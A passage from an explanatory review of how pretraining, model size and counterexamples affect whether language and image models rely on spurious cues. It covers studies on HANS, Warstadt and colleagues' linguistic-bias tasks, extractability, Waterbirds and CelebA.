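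Models with more pretraining text and more parameters generally had smaller gaps, but the largest reduction, from replacing RoBERTa-base with RoBERTa-large, averaged only 1.2 points. In one exception, RoBERTa-base seemed to depend more than BERT-base on how many names in the passage fit the type of question, such as how many people are named when the question asks "who". Mikula and colleagues speculate that more pretraining text may make models more likely to use such a shortcut. If so, this resembles how ImageNet pretraining led the Waterbirds models to use human faces as a cue.

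Training on a wide range of tasks had mixed results. Flan-T5, trained on more than 1,800 tasks including SQuAD, had gaps almost as small as those of human annotators. T0, which was also trained on many tasks but not on SQuAD, had larger gaps than the models fine-tuned on SQuAD.

Models trained on other question-answering datasets often relied on the same cues to a similar degree, so a good score on a new dataset can come from a shortcut that works there too. In one case, a training method meant to reduce reliance on a cue raised average scores on three other datasets by 2.8 points while increasing reliance on that cue. Training on AdversarialQA, whose questions people wrote to defeat a model, reduced reliance on every cue whose effect went beyond natural differences in difficulty.

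### Language models of 2025 and 2026

Language models with billions of parameters still fail on HANS after fine-tuning on little data. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, fine-tuned LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on a small subset of MNLI. Both scored 92% to 93% on MNLI, above all of Tu and colleagues' models. On HANS they scored 69.6% and 72.2%, below RoBERTa-large, which has less than a twentieth as many parameters. They got over 99% of the entailment pairs right, but only 39.2% and 45.1% of the non-entailment pairs. A small subset of MNLI has fewer counterexamples than the full set, so these results suggest that extra parameters cannot replace counterexamples, though they may still help.

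Gao and colleagues also tested a case with no counterexamples. Each of 200 training examples gave two numbers and an answer that was both the first number plus two and the second number minus two. They then tested LLaMA on pairs for which the two rules give different answers, such as 17 and 5, where the answer is 19 under the first rule and 3 under the second. Its answers fitted the first rule 65.3% of the time and the second 34.7%. Training with written hints that distinguished the right rule from the wrong one raised accuracy to at least 96%, whichever rule the researchers chose as correct. A similar method helped much less on HANS, where it raised LLaMA's accuracy on the non-entailment pairs from 39.2% to 47.5%.

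Counterexamples may not be enough to stop a model from relying on a very reliable cue. In another of their experiments, LLaMA learned to diagnose patients from written case descriptions, some of which included a suggested diagnosis. The suggestion was right in 70% of those training cases, and the other 30% served as counterexamples. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model's accuracy was 65.8% without a suggestion and 37.0% with a misleading one. A possible reason is that the suggestions were right more often during training than the model could be from the clinical evidence.

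Further training can also undo what a model has learned from counterexamples. Zhang and Pavlick fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on MNLI and then trained it on artificial pairs filtered so that complete word overlap always meant entailment. Its accuracy on HANS pairs with overlap but no entailment fell towards zero. Training on unfiltered pairs, which included some counterexamples, did not consistently make the model worse.

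The effect of pretraining also differs from cue to cue. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose surface cues, then edited examples to remove each cue without changing the correct label. If the prediction shifted, the classifier was using the cue. Of ten cues from MNLI, BERT-base used nine and RoBERTa-base six. RoBERTa-base also scored higher on HANS, with 74.5% against 52.4% for BERT-base. But it did worse on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, in which mentions of groups such as religions or races are a spurious feature. Its worst-group accuracy there was 55.7%, against 59.0% for BERT-base.

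## How much pretraining a model needs before it prefers the deeper feature

BERT failed on HANS even though it did well on tests that require telling a subject from an object, so it apparently had the information it needed but relied on word overlap anyway. Representing a feature is therefore different from preferring it. A model represents a feature if a classifier built on the model can learn to detect the feature reliably. It prefers the feature if, after fine-tuning on data that fit both that feature and another one, its answers follow that feature rather than the other.

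Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, measured the two separately and asked how much pretraining each one takes.

### Training data that fit two rules

In one task, the model learns to sort sentences into "yes" and "no". In the training data, every "yes" sentence has a main verb ending in "-ing" and contains the word "the", as in "These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase". The "no" sentences have neither property, but each has a verb ending in "-ing" in a subordinate clause, so a model cannot succeed by looking for "-ing" anywhere in the sentence. It can succeed by checking whether the main verb ends in "-ing", which is the linguistic rule, or by looking for "the", which is the surface rule.

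The test sentences separate the two rules. Half have a main verb in "-ing" and no "the", and the other half have "the" and a main verb without "-ing". They come from different templates than the training sentences, so memorising the training patterns doesn't help a model.

Warstadt and colleagues built 20 such tasks by pairing each of four linguistic features with each of five surface features. The other linguistic features were whether the sentence has an adjective, whether it has an irregular past-tense verb, and whether it resembles "Sue is eager to sleep" or "Sue is likely to sleep". "Eager" describes Sue, while "likely" describes her sleeping, and linguists call this difference control versus raising. The other surface features were whether the sentence starts with "the", whether "the" comes before "a", whether the sentence is in title case, and whether it is longer than a set length.

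Each of the nine features had a control task whose labels depended on that feature alone. If a model did badly on a feature's control task, the researchers left out its results on the tasks that used the feature, since a model can't prefer a feature it does not represent.

Their measure is the linguistic bias score, which is the Matthews correlation between the model's answers and the labels that the linguistic rule gives. If a and b are the numbers of correct "yes" and "no" answers, and c and d the numbers of wrong "yes" and "no" answers, the score is

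(ab − cd) / √((a + c)(a + d)(b + c)(b + d)).

The table works this out for four imaginary models on ten test sentences.

| Model | "Yes" to the 5 sentences with an "-ing" main verb and no "the" | "Yes" to the 5 sentences with "the" and another main verb | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the verb | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Follows "the" | 0 | 5 | −1 |
| Mostly follows the verb | 4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Says "yes" too often | 4 | 3 | 0.22 |

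For the third model, a and b are 4 and c and d are 1, so the score is (16 − 1)/25 = 0.6. The fourth model also gets four of the first five sentences right, but it outputs "yes" for most of the others too, so its score is much lower. A score near zero is hard to interpret, because the model may be using both features or neither.

### Early representation, late preference

Warstadt and colleagues pretrained twelve RoBERTa-style models, three on each of four amounts of text from 1 million to 1 billion words. They also tested the public RoBERTa-base, whose pretraining text they estimated at 30 billion words. They then fine-tuned every model on every task, both on purely ambiguous data and on data with 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the 10,000 training sentences replaced by counterexamples, whose labels followed the linguistic rule and contradicted the surface rule.

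Most models did almost perfectly on the control tasks, but those pretrained on less than 100 million words did poorly on the adjective and control-versus-raising features. Models needed far more pretraining text to prefer linguistic features.

| Pretraining text | Counterexamples needed before the linguistic rule starts to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million words | 100 are not enough for a full switch |
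| 10 million words | between 30 and 100 |
| 100 million words | between 30 and 100 |
| 1 billion words | between 10 and 30 |
| About 30 billion words (RoBERTa-base) | often none |

Without counterexamples, even RoBERTa-base adopted the surface rule much of the time. But when the surface feature was the word "the", it usually used the linguistic feature instead, which none of the other models did. Some surface features were also much easier to ignore than others. Most models ignored sentence length without any counterexamples, while title case was the hardest to ignore. In the task that paired title case with irregular verbs, RoBERTa-base needed 10 counterexamples, and the models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100.

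These results support the part of the removal view that says pretraining changes which feature a model tends to use, but it is less clear what in the pretraining is responsible. The researchers chose smaller models for the smaller text collections to prevent overfitting, so the number of parameters also varied. RoBERTa-base was trained on news and web pages as well, while the twelve new models were trained only on Wikipedia and self-published books. The largest change in preference therefore coincided with a change in both the amount and variety of text, and the evidence for it comes from a single pretrained model.

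Cohen-Wang and colleagues' reasoning predicts something like these results, even though they argue that pretraining does not correct biased data. Suppose a linear model receives two numbers for each sentence, one for the verb and one for "the", and each is +1 or −1. In the ambiguous fine-tuning data the two numbers are always equal, so each training step changes both weights by the same amount, and the difference between the weights stays where pretraining left it. In a test sentence the numbers have opposite signs, so the answer depends only on that difference. Pretraining therefore determines which rule the model follows, because the ambiguous data contain no information about which rule is right. Counterexamples do contain that information, so training on them changes the difference.

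Natural language inference is harder than any of the 20 tasks, and Warstadt and colleagues note that RoBERTa-base still takes shortcuts on it. They suggest that a model needs more data both to represent and to prefer a feature that combines syntax, meaning and world knowledge. That would explain why Tu and colleagues' pretrained models did badly on HANS without counterexamples.

### How easily a model can extract a feature

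A control task shows that a model can learn to detect a feature, but it gives little information about how much effort this takes. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) measured that effort in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*. They hypothesized that a fine-tuned model's use of a feature depends on how easy the feature is to extract after pretraining and on how much evidence the fine-tuning data provide against the competing cue.

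They measured extractability by minimum description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the feature's labels to someone who already has the model's representations. To estimate it, they trained a classifier on growing portions of the data and added up its errors on each next portion. The total is small when the classifier learns quickly. The relative extractability is the spurious feature's total divided by the core feature's total, so it is above 1 when the core feature is easier to extract.

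The first experiment trained a small network, without pretraining, on sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was always the presence of the number 2. When the core feature was the presence of the number 1, the two features were about equally easy to extract, and the network made no errors once 0.1% of its training examples were counterexamples. When the core feature was that the first number equals the last, its description was about a thousand times longer than the spurious feature's, and the network kept failing even when a large share of the examples were counterexamples.

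They then fine-tuned pretrained models to judge whether sentences were grammatical, using 20 pairs of features. "No student who was wrong ever resigned" is grammatical because "no" applies to the whole sentence, which "ever" requires. "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" is ungrammatical because its negation is in the wrong place. A model that just looks for a negation word accepts both. For each pair, they found the lowest share of counterexamples at which the model became nearly perfect. The easier the core feature was to extract relative to the spurious one, the fewer counterexamples the model needed. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the core feature was easier to extract, models used it even if the data contained no counterexamples.

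This suggests that representing a feature and preferring it differ by degree. After 10 million words of pretraining, a model may pass a control task even though "the" is still much easier to extract than the form of the main verb, and more pretraining may narrow that gap. Lovering and colleagues did not test this directly, because they compared finished models without varying the amount of pretraining. They also say they have not shown that extractability is the cause. They measured extractability by training the whole model to detect each feature. This is close to the fine-tuning whose outcome the measure predicts, so some of the correlation is unsurprising.

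*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the idea to fine-tuning with rewards. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) proposes that the same two factors determine how strongly a multilingual model separates its knowledge by language. This separation can stop the model from recalling in one language a fact it learned in another.

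### The same design on larger and newer models

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports scores that do not fit the idea that preference for the linguistic rule simply grows with pretraining text. If it did, a model pretrained on trillions of words should nearly always choose that rule. The challenge was a 2023 competition to pretrain models on no more than 100 million words. The organisers tested the entries on six of the 20 ambiguous tasks, and also fine-tuned RoBERTa-base and Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 for comparison.

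| Model | Pretraining text | Average score, six tasks | Main verb against "the" | Control or raising against "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 2 trillion tokens | −0.24 | −0.77 | 0.93 |
| RoBERTa-base | about 30 billion words | −0.37 | −0.95 | 0.46 |
| OPT-125M (baseline) | 100 million words | −0.39 | −0.76 | 0.35 |
| ELC-BERT (entry) | 100 million words | 0.10 | 0.71 | −0.51 |
| Contextualizer (entry) | 100 million words | 0.24 | −0.32 | 0.88 |

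Llama 2 did only slightly better than a baseline with a tiny fraction of its training text and parameters, while the two winning entries had positive average scores. Both got more training out of the same words. ELC-BERT's developers ran through the text more than 450 times, and Contextualizer's recombined its passages in 40 ways. The organisers credit ELC-BERT's changes to the architecture and Contextualizer's arrangement of the data. Extra training alone does not explain Contextualizer's results, because recombining the passages worked better than running through the same samples 40 times. Most other entries had negative scores. *Mini Minds* (2023), which describes two of the small models, reports scores above 0.9 on most control tasks and lower scores when the training data were ambiguous, so these models too could represent features that they did not prefer.

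RoBERTa-base's average of −0.37 is also hard to reconcile with its behaviour in 2020. The six tasks leave out sentence length, a cue that models tend to ignore, and the organisers used their own fine-tuning settings and removed sentences with rare words. The score evidently depends on which tasks are included, and perhaps on the fine-tuning settings, as well as on the model.

More recent experiments ranked 37 features of all kinds instead of contrasting linguistic features with surface ones. The experimenters fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, on passages in which two features always went together, such as code in Spanish and prose in English, and then tested it on Spanish prose and English code. The model sorted these passages by language. From 663 such pairings, the experimenters gave each feature a strength, similar to a chess rating, so that the difference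 between two strengths predicts how firmly the model follows one feature over the other. When they left a pair out and predicted it from the rest, they correctly identified the feature the model favored 92% of the time.

The strongest features included the language of the passage and "leetspeak", which replaces letters with digits. The weakest included whether a passage contained lies or harmful advice. The order changed only moderately with scale, with a rank correlation of 0.82 between the 1.7-billion-parameter model and one with 32 billion. In a 27-billion-parameter model, the weak safety-related features became stronger, harmful advice most of all. The experimenters also found that the number of counterexamples mattered, but their share of the data did not. AI agents did much of the work. The experimenters thought it more likely than not that at least one of their conclusions was wrong,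 but put the chance that the overall story was correct at around 80%.

Two papers from 2026 looked for preferences in pretraining itself, using models small enough to pretrain from scratch. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) found that models needed only 10 million words to do better than chance on grammatical rules for which the text offers little direct evidence, although they improved more slowly than children do as the amount of text grew. That is far less than the billion words or more in the 2020 experiments, probably because the test is easier. The model only has to assign the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one, rather than choose between two rules that fit its fine-tuning data equally well.

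In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a preference learned in one round of pretraining carries over to the next. They used sentences such as "Dogs on the donkey play the cello", where the verb agrees with "dogs", not the nearer noun "donkey". They pretrained small models on 50 million tokens that either included or excluded such sentences, then on English text without them. When the first round was in English, including the sentences raised accuracy on them from 56.0% to 61.5%, where guessing gives 50%. When it was in German, Russian or Japanese, including them added between 0.5 and 1.7 points, and on a smaller second test German lowered accuracy. When the two rounds had separate vocabularies, the benefit disappeared even from English to English. At this scale, the models seem to have learned something tied more to particular words than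 to an abstract rule.

### What the experimenter decides

Programs or language models wrote the sentences in most of these experiments. Warstadt and colleagues' templates produced oddities such as "The lawyer was sinking all canoes". Such sentences don't harm a test of whether a verb ends in "-ing", but they make the results a poor guide to how many counterexamples a model would need in ordinary text, where cues are rarely perfect and several compete at once. The researchers also dropped features that their models could not represent, such as whether a sentence contains a pair of antonyms, which only RoBERTa-base learned to detect. The comparison between representing a feature and preferring it therefore covers fairly simple features.

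It is hard to call either rule in the ambiguous tasks the right one, because nothing in the training data favours the main verb over the word "the". A person who sorted the sentences by "the" would have made no mistake. In natural language inference, by contrast, the meaning of the task determines the right rule, since a sentence either follows from another or it doesn't. The linguistic bias score measures how closely a model's generalizations match what researchers usually want. That is useful because real datasets also leave the intended rule unstated, but a negative score does not by itself mean the model made an error.

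A developer can also name the intended feature in an instruction. In the feature-strength experiments, this usually moved the fine-tuned model towards that feature, even where the model had preferred another one. It did not work for the strongest features, which had little room to gain. At 1.7 billion parameters it often failed for difficult features such as lying, though it worked for lying at 27 billion.

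## What model size and pretraining change when the training data are biased

In the experiments on text, larger models often also had more pretraining, so it was hard to tell what each contributed. Image experiments come closer to separating the two, because a researcher can widen a network while keeping everything else fixed, or train the same network with and without pretraining. Much of this work uses two datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA. CelebA is a collection of photographs of faces, and the task is to judge whether the person has blond hair. In CelebA, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so gender is a spurious feature and blond men are the main counterexamples.

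### Larger models under two kinds of training

Reweighting, a common way to protect rare groups, divides the error on each training example by its group's share of the data, so that every group counts equally. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested this method on models of increasing size, including overparameterised ones, which have more than enough parameters to fit every training example.

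"An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations" tested models of different sizes on two datasets. For Waterbirds, each picture went through a pretrained network with fixed weights, whose outputs were combined at random into between 1 and 10,000 new features, and a simple classifier was trained on those features. The model that did best on the worst group, meaning the group with the highest error, had 90 features and got 17.7% of that group's training pictures and 26.6% of its test pictures wrong. Among models large enough to get every training picture right, the lowest worst-group test error was 42.4%. For CelebA, the paper used a small image network at different widths, and the worst-group error rose from 25.6% for the narrowest version to over 60% for versions that fitted all the training data. The average error fell as the models grew on both datasets,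 so a developer who looked only at the average would have chosen a large model.

Sagawa and colleagues explain this by memorisation. A model that fits every training example handles some with a general rule and memorises the rest, and training favours the solution that memorises least. Suppose a training set has the same proportions as the 1,000 photographs of cows and camels described earlier. The background rule is wrong on 50 photographs and the shape rule on 80, so a large model memorises less if it uses the background. A small model cannot memorise the 50 exceptions, and reweighting increases the penalty for getting them wrong, so it has to use the shape.

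Experiments on artificial data supported this account. With 3,000 examples, of which 90% fitted the cue, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the error of very large models levelled off at around 55%. When the researchers replaced the cue with noise, or made the groups equal in size, the large models did better than the small ones. They also proved that if counterexamples are rare enough and the cue is much less noisy than the core feature, a large enough linear model gets at least two thirds of the worst group wrong.

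Reweighting doesn't prevent this in the linear case, because a classifier that can fit every example ends up with the same decision rule whatever weights the examples carry. Sagawa and colleagues found that it works better to remove examples at random from the larger groups until all the groups are the same size. In the cow and camel example this leaves 100 photographs, of which the background rule gets 50 wrong and the shape rule about 8, so a model using the shape rule now has fewer examples to memorise. On CelebA they kept 3.4% of the data, and a large model reached a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best reweighted model. Average error was about the same, and larger models now did better on the worst group too.

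Pham and colleagues reached a different conclusion about size, partly because they used ordinary training, which needs no group labels. Sagawa and colleagues had also found that ordinary training gives poor worst-group accuracy at any size, so a larger model can't lose good accuracy that a small one had. When Pham and colleagues repeated the random-features experiment on Waterbirds with ordinary training, the worst-group error fell as they added features, then levelled off at around 50%.

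The two studies also enlarged different parts of the model. In the random-features experiment, the pretrained network stayed the same and only the layer on top of it grew, so the larger models had no better information about birds than the smaller ones. Pham and colleagues also varied the size of the pretrained network. Replacing the 18-layer image network ResNet18 with the 152-layer ResNet152 reduced worst-group error on Waterbirds by about 18%. Larger pretrained versions of BERT also did better on the worst group of MNLI, but size made little difference on two CelebA tasks.

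| Experiment | Training | What grew | Effect on worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues, Waterbirds | Reweighted | Layer on top of a fixed pretrained network | Rose, from 26.6% to at least 42.4% |
| Sagawa and colleagues, CelebA | Reweighted | Width of the network | Rose, from 25.6% to over 60% |
| Sagawa and colleagues, CelebA | Equal-sized groups | Width of the network | Fell, to 15.1% |
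| Pham and colleagues, Waterbirds | Ordinary | Layer on top of a fixed pretrained network | Fell, then stayed near 50% |
| Pham and colleagues, Waterbirds | Ordinary | The pretrained network | Fell |
| Pham and colleagues, CelebA | Ordinary | The pretrained network | Little change |
| Pham and colleagues, several datasets | Ordinary | A network trained from scratch | Little change |

### Better features, badly weighted

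A network can fail on a rare group because it never learned to detect the core feature, or because it detects the feature but gives it too little weight. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) separated these causes in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*. They trained a network on the biased data, then replaced its last layer, which turns the network's features into an answer, with a new one trained on held-out data with equal-sized groups. If the network then does well on the worst group, the earlier layers must have learned to detect the core feature.

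On Waterbirds, a ResNet-50 with ordinary training had a worst-group accuracy of 68.8%, compared with 90.6% for one trained to directly minimise the worst group's error. After the researchers replaced the last layer of each network, they scored 91.1% and 90.0%, respectively. The ordinary network had learned to recognise the birds about as well as the other, but its last layer relied too much on the background.

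One experiment compared a ResNet-50 started from random weights with four pretrained on ImageNet. One of the four was pretrained with the ImageNet labels, and the other three (DINO, SimCLR and Barlow Twins) learned from the images alone. All five networks were fine-tuned on the biased data, and then their last layers were replaced. On Waterbirds and a satellite-image dataset, the network started from random weights did much worse than the pretrained ones, but on CelebA it was only slightly worse. Pretraining with labels worked best, but the other methods came close, so whether a network was pretrained mattered more than the method.

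Waterbirds is an unusually favourable test for pretraining. An ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.2% with only a new last layer trained on Waterbirds. A larger network, pretrained on a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, reached 94.0%, and fine-tuning its features on Waterbirds raised this only to 94.3%. Many of the bird species in Waterbirds are classes in the larger ImageNet, so this network had already learned much of the task.

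On CelebA, good features helped little while the last layer still reflected biased data. Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned 78 networks on the dataset, and the best worst-group accuracy was 51%. That network had an average accuracy of 95.45%, while a much larger one reached 96.2%. With new last layers, worst-group accuracy rose roughly in line with average accuracy and reached 92.2%. The stronger networks had better hair-colour features, as the removal view predicts, but ordinary training on biased data kept them from making full use of those features. Similarly, language models can represent a linguistic feature without preferring it.

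### The theorem in two dimensions

Cohen-Wang and colleagues argue that pretraining cannot correct this kind of bias. In their theorem on logistic regression, described earlier, the fine-tuned weights are the sum of two parts. One part depends only on the fine-tuning data, and the other is the component of the starting weights that is perpendicular to every training example.

In a simplified example, a model labels photographs as cats or dogs using two numbers and no information about the animal itself. The first number is +1 for an indoor picture and −1 for an outdoor one. The second is 1 for a picture taken at night and 0 for one taken in daytime. The model multiplies each number by its weight, adds the results, and answers "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. All the training pictures were taken in daytime, and half were taken indoors. Cats make up 90% of the indoor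 animals, and dogs make up 90% of the outdoor ones.

Training then brings the first weight to ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2, because the model's error is lowest when it assigns a 90% chance of a cat to an indoor picture. Training never changes the second weight, because its input is zero in every training picture.

| | Starting weights | Weights after training | Accuracy by day | Accuracy at night | Accuracy with the indoor pattern reversed |
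|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | (−1, 3) | (2.2, 3) | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Pretrained start | (1, 0) | (2.2, 0) | 90% | 90% | 10% |

At night, the randomly initialized model adds 3 to every total and always answers "cat". The pretrained model has learned to ignore darkness, so it does as well at night as by day. But both models give the same weight to the setting (indoors or outdoors) and fail equally badly when most of the cats are outdoors.

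The general proof first shows that, among weights that are combinations of the training examples, the training error has a single lowest point, which training reaches from any starting point among those weights. It then shows that training from any other starting point follows the same path, while the part of the weights orthogonal to the data stays unchanged.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues call the reversed pattern an in-support shift, because every input in the new data could reasonably have come from the training data and only the proportions have changed. The night pictures are an out-of-support shift, because they could not reasonably have come from the training data. The researchers claim that pretraining can help only with out-of-support shifts.

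The division depends on whether the training data contain any counterexamples. If every training cat were indoors and every dog outdoors, an outdoor cat would be outside the support of the training data, and the starting weights could affect how the model treats it, as in the ambiguous language tasks.

### Tints, sketches and hair colour

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the claim on neural networks by tinting ImageNet photographs, so that a single colour made up a quarter of each pixel's mix. In the in-support test, half the training pictures had a tint specific to their class and the other half had random tints, as did all the test pictures. In the out-of-support test, the training pictures had no tint and the test pictures had random tints. For a second in-support test, they changed how common each class was, and for a second out-of-support test, they turned the test pictures upside down.

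Researchers fine-tuned two pretrained networks, one of them CLIP, in several ways and compared them with a network of the same design trained from scratch. The pretrained networks had substantial effective robustness to unseen tints and upside-down pictures, but almost none to the spurious tint or the change in class frequencies. The spurious-tint result is direct evidence about shortcuts because the researchers planted the cue and then broke its link with the label. The result held for most strengths of the cue.

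Pretraining did give some effective robustness in one case, when 90% of the training pictures had their class's colour. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that so few pictures then had a random tint that the test was nearly out of support, and that pretraining helped the network learn from those few. This resembles Tu and colleagues' explanation of how pretrained language models use rare counterexamples.

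The result also depended on how far fine-tuning changed the network. A version of CLIP that could already classify the pictures before fine-tuning kept substantial effective robustness to the spurious tint when it was fine-tuned with a low learning rate or for only a few rounds. These settings lowered accuracy on both the ordinary and the shifted pictures, so a developer aiming for the best accuracy would not choose them. But BERT's accuracy on HANS improved with longer fine-tuning. A plausible reason for the difference is that CLIP started with a usable rule that did not depend on tint, and further training on tinted pictures taught it to use the tint.

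The evidence from natural photographs is harder to interpret. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet with 55 pretrained models fine-tuned on it. They measured the pretrained models' effective robustness, which is how far their accuracy exceeded the level predicted from the trend among the models trained from scratch. Some pretrained models had large effective robustness on a set of sketches of the same objects, but none, including the largest, exceeded 1.80 points on ImageNetV2. The ImageNetV2 result shows a limit to what pretraining fixes but is weak evidence about shortcuts. ImageNetV2 looks much like ImageNet, and the lower scores on it may come from harder pictures, as its creators suggested, rather than from the failure of a particular cue.

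They trained a classifier to tell ImageNet pictures from those in each shifted set, and used it to find the shifted pictures that looked like ImageNet ones. On the sketches and on a set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions, pretraining helped much more with the unfamiliar-looking pictures than with the familiar-looking ones. The difference shrank but remained large when they compared pictures of similar difficulty. But only 162 of the 50,889 sketches counted as familiar-looking, so the result for that group is based on few pictures.

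Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested their advice to fine-tune on a small set of unbiased examples. They used 64 CelebA pictures of women, half of them originals and half copies in which an image-editing model had changed only the hair colour. Each person appeared both blond and non-blond, so gender, age and every other attribute were useless for predicting hair colour.

Fine-tuning CLIP on the whole of CelebA gave very little effective robustness. Fine-tuning it on the 64 pictures gave high accuracy and effective robustness. This model also performed better on men than models trained from scratch on the same kind of data, even though its fine-tuning data included none. Models trained from scratch on the edited pictures also gained effective robustness but needed many more examples to approach the same accuracy. Fine-tuning on a simpler set of 64 women, half of them blond, also worked, though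 less well.

A developer using this method doesn't need to list the cues to remove, but must know the core feature and be able to edit it without changing anything else. The experiments also used more than 64 pictures, because the researchers chose the training settings by averaging results over many sets of 64, drawn from a pool of 16,000 original and edited pictures. A developer with only 64 would have to choose the settings some other way.

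### Do the results conflict?

Pham and colleagues recommend larger pretrained models, which seems to conflict with Cohen-Wang and colleagues' view that scale cannot overcome biased data. Much of the disagreement comes from what they measure. Pham and colleagues report worst-group error, while Cohen-Wang and colleagues report effective robustness, which leaves out general gains in accuracy. A larger network can therefore make far fewer mistakes on the worst group and still have zero effective robustness.

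The theorem is about a linear model with fixed features, whereas a deep network learns its features. Pretraining can make the core feature easier to detect, so a pretrained network can learn something different from the same biased data. Suppose a network makes two predictions of "cow" or "camel" for each photograph, one from the background and one from the animal. The background prediction is right for 95% of the training photographs. The animal prediction is right for 80% of them in a network trained from scratch and 99% in a pretrained one.

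If the two readings make their errors independently, logistic regression gives each a weight equal to the logarithm of its odds of being right. The background gets a weight of 2.9 in both networks, while the animal gets 1.4 in the network trained from scratch and 4.6 in the pretrained one. When the readings disagree, the network trained from scratch follows the background, so it gets every counterexample wrong. The pretrained network follows the animal and gets 99% of the counterexamples right, even though the fine-tuning data were equally biased for both.

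Ordinary accuracy also rises in this example, from 95% to 99%, and effective robustness would count only the gain on the counterexamples beyond what is usual for a model that accurate. That baseline is hard to establish on Waterbirds, because models trained from scratch on so few pictures are much less accurate than pretrained ones. Shah and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 reached an average accuracy of 63.9% from scratch and 89.1% with ImageNet pretraining. A line fitted to the models trained from scratch would have to extend far beyond their accuracy to predict the pretrained models' scores.

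This account also explains why the datasets differ. Networks learn a lot about birds from ImageNet, so pretraining makes the core feature of Waterbirds much easier to extract, and larger pretrained networks do better on the worst group. Pretraining adds little on CelebA because a network that starts from random weights learns features nearly as good as a pretrained one's. On CelebA, Pham and colleagues found no benefit from size, Cohen-Wang and colleagues found very little effective robustness, and none of Izmailov and colleagues' 78 fine-tuned networks classified much more than half of the worst group correctly.

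The counterexample results for language models fit as well. Pretraining helped on HANS only when the counterexamples stayed in MNLI, since without them no other rule fit the fine-tuning data much better than the shortcut. So Cohen-Wang and colleagues' rule of thumb describes what pretraining does beyond making a model more accurate. It is too pessimistic about how many mistakes a fine-tuned model will make on a rare group wherever pretraining has taught the model the core feature.

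### Cues that pretraining adds

Shah and colleagues found that ImageNet pretraining made networks rely less on the colour yellow as a cue for landbirds but led them to use human faces as one. To find these cues, they trained many networks on random subsets of the data and fitted a linear model to the results, which estimated how much each training picture affected the prediction for each test picture. They then removed the part of these estimates that the pretrained networks shared with networks trained from scratch, and searched the remainder for groups of test pictures that the training data affected in similar ways.

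To check that the networks were using the cues, the researchers pasted yellow squares or faces into other test pictures and measured how the average confidence in "landbird" changed.

| Patch added to the picture | Trained from scratch | Pretrained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow square | +12% | −4% |
| Human face | −1% | +4% |

The paper also reports smaller effects in the same direction for the same test, such as 9% for the yellow square and 3% for the face, perhaps because the effect grows with the size of the patch. Pretraining removed a larger shortcut than it added, but two cues are too few to say whether total reliance on shortcuts rose or fell. A person also had to look at each set of pictures and guess what they had in common.

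A network can also carry an association from pretraining into a task where nothing in the fine-tuning data supports it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers pretrained a network on ImageNet, which has a tennis ball class, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures without one. The network remained highly sensitive to tennis balls in a picture, while a network trained only on CIFAR-10 was not. Pretraining therefore determined how the network handled an unfamiliar input, which the theorem allows, but here the effect was harmful.

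Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, measured how pretraining changes the ease with which a network learns a cue. They call this ease availability. It starts from a table K, called the neural tangent kernel, whose entry for two pictures shows how strongly a training step on one changes the network's output for the other. If g is a list of labels, each +1 or −1, its availability is

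A = gᵀKg / (‖g‖² ‖K‖),

where ‖g‖² is the number of pictures and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of K. The score is high when a training step on one picture mostly affects other pictures with the same label.

Suppose a network is trained on pictures of a dark cat, a light cat, a dark dog and a light dog. Each picture affects itself with strength 1, the other picture of the same colour with 0.8, the other picture of the same animal with 0.2, and the remaining picture not at all. Sorting by colour then has an availability of 0.62 and sorting by animal 0.15, so the network will learn colour faster. If pretraining swapped the 0.8 and the 0.2, the network would learn the animal faster.

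Lim and colleagues found this kind of change in a real network, a ResNet-18 trained to tell dogs from cats on pictures in which 95% of the cats and 5% of the dogs were dark. Without pretraining, the color shortcut was more available than the true label early and late in training, and the network's answers on test pictures depended on it. With ImageNet pretraining and the same training pictures, the true label was more available throughout, and the answers mostly followed it. ImageNet contains dogs and cats, so the pretrained network already had features that separated them.

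On Waterbirds and CelebA, the shortcut stayed more available than the true label even in a pretrained ResNet-18. This evidence is weaker because the average difference on Waterbirds was 0.015, with a spread of 0.045 across five runs, and the researchers defined the shortcut by looking at the network's own mistakes. Still, the pretrained network recognised 93% of the waterbirds shown over water and only 47% of those shown over land. Its ImageNet features may have helped less here because waterbirds and landbirds, unlike dogs and cats, are groupings that cut across ImageNet's many bird classes.

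## Whether diverse web data makes image classifiers robust

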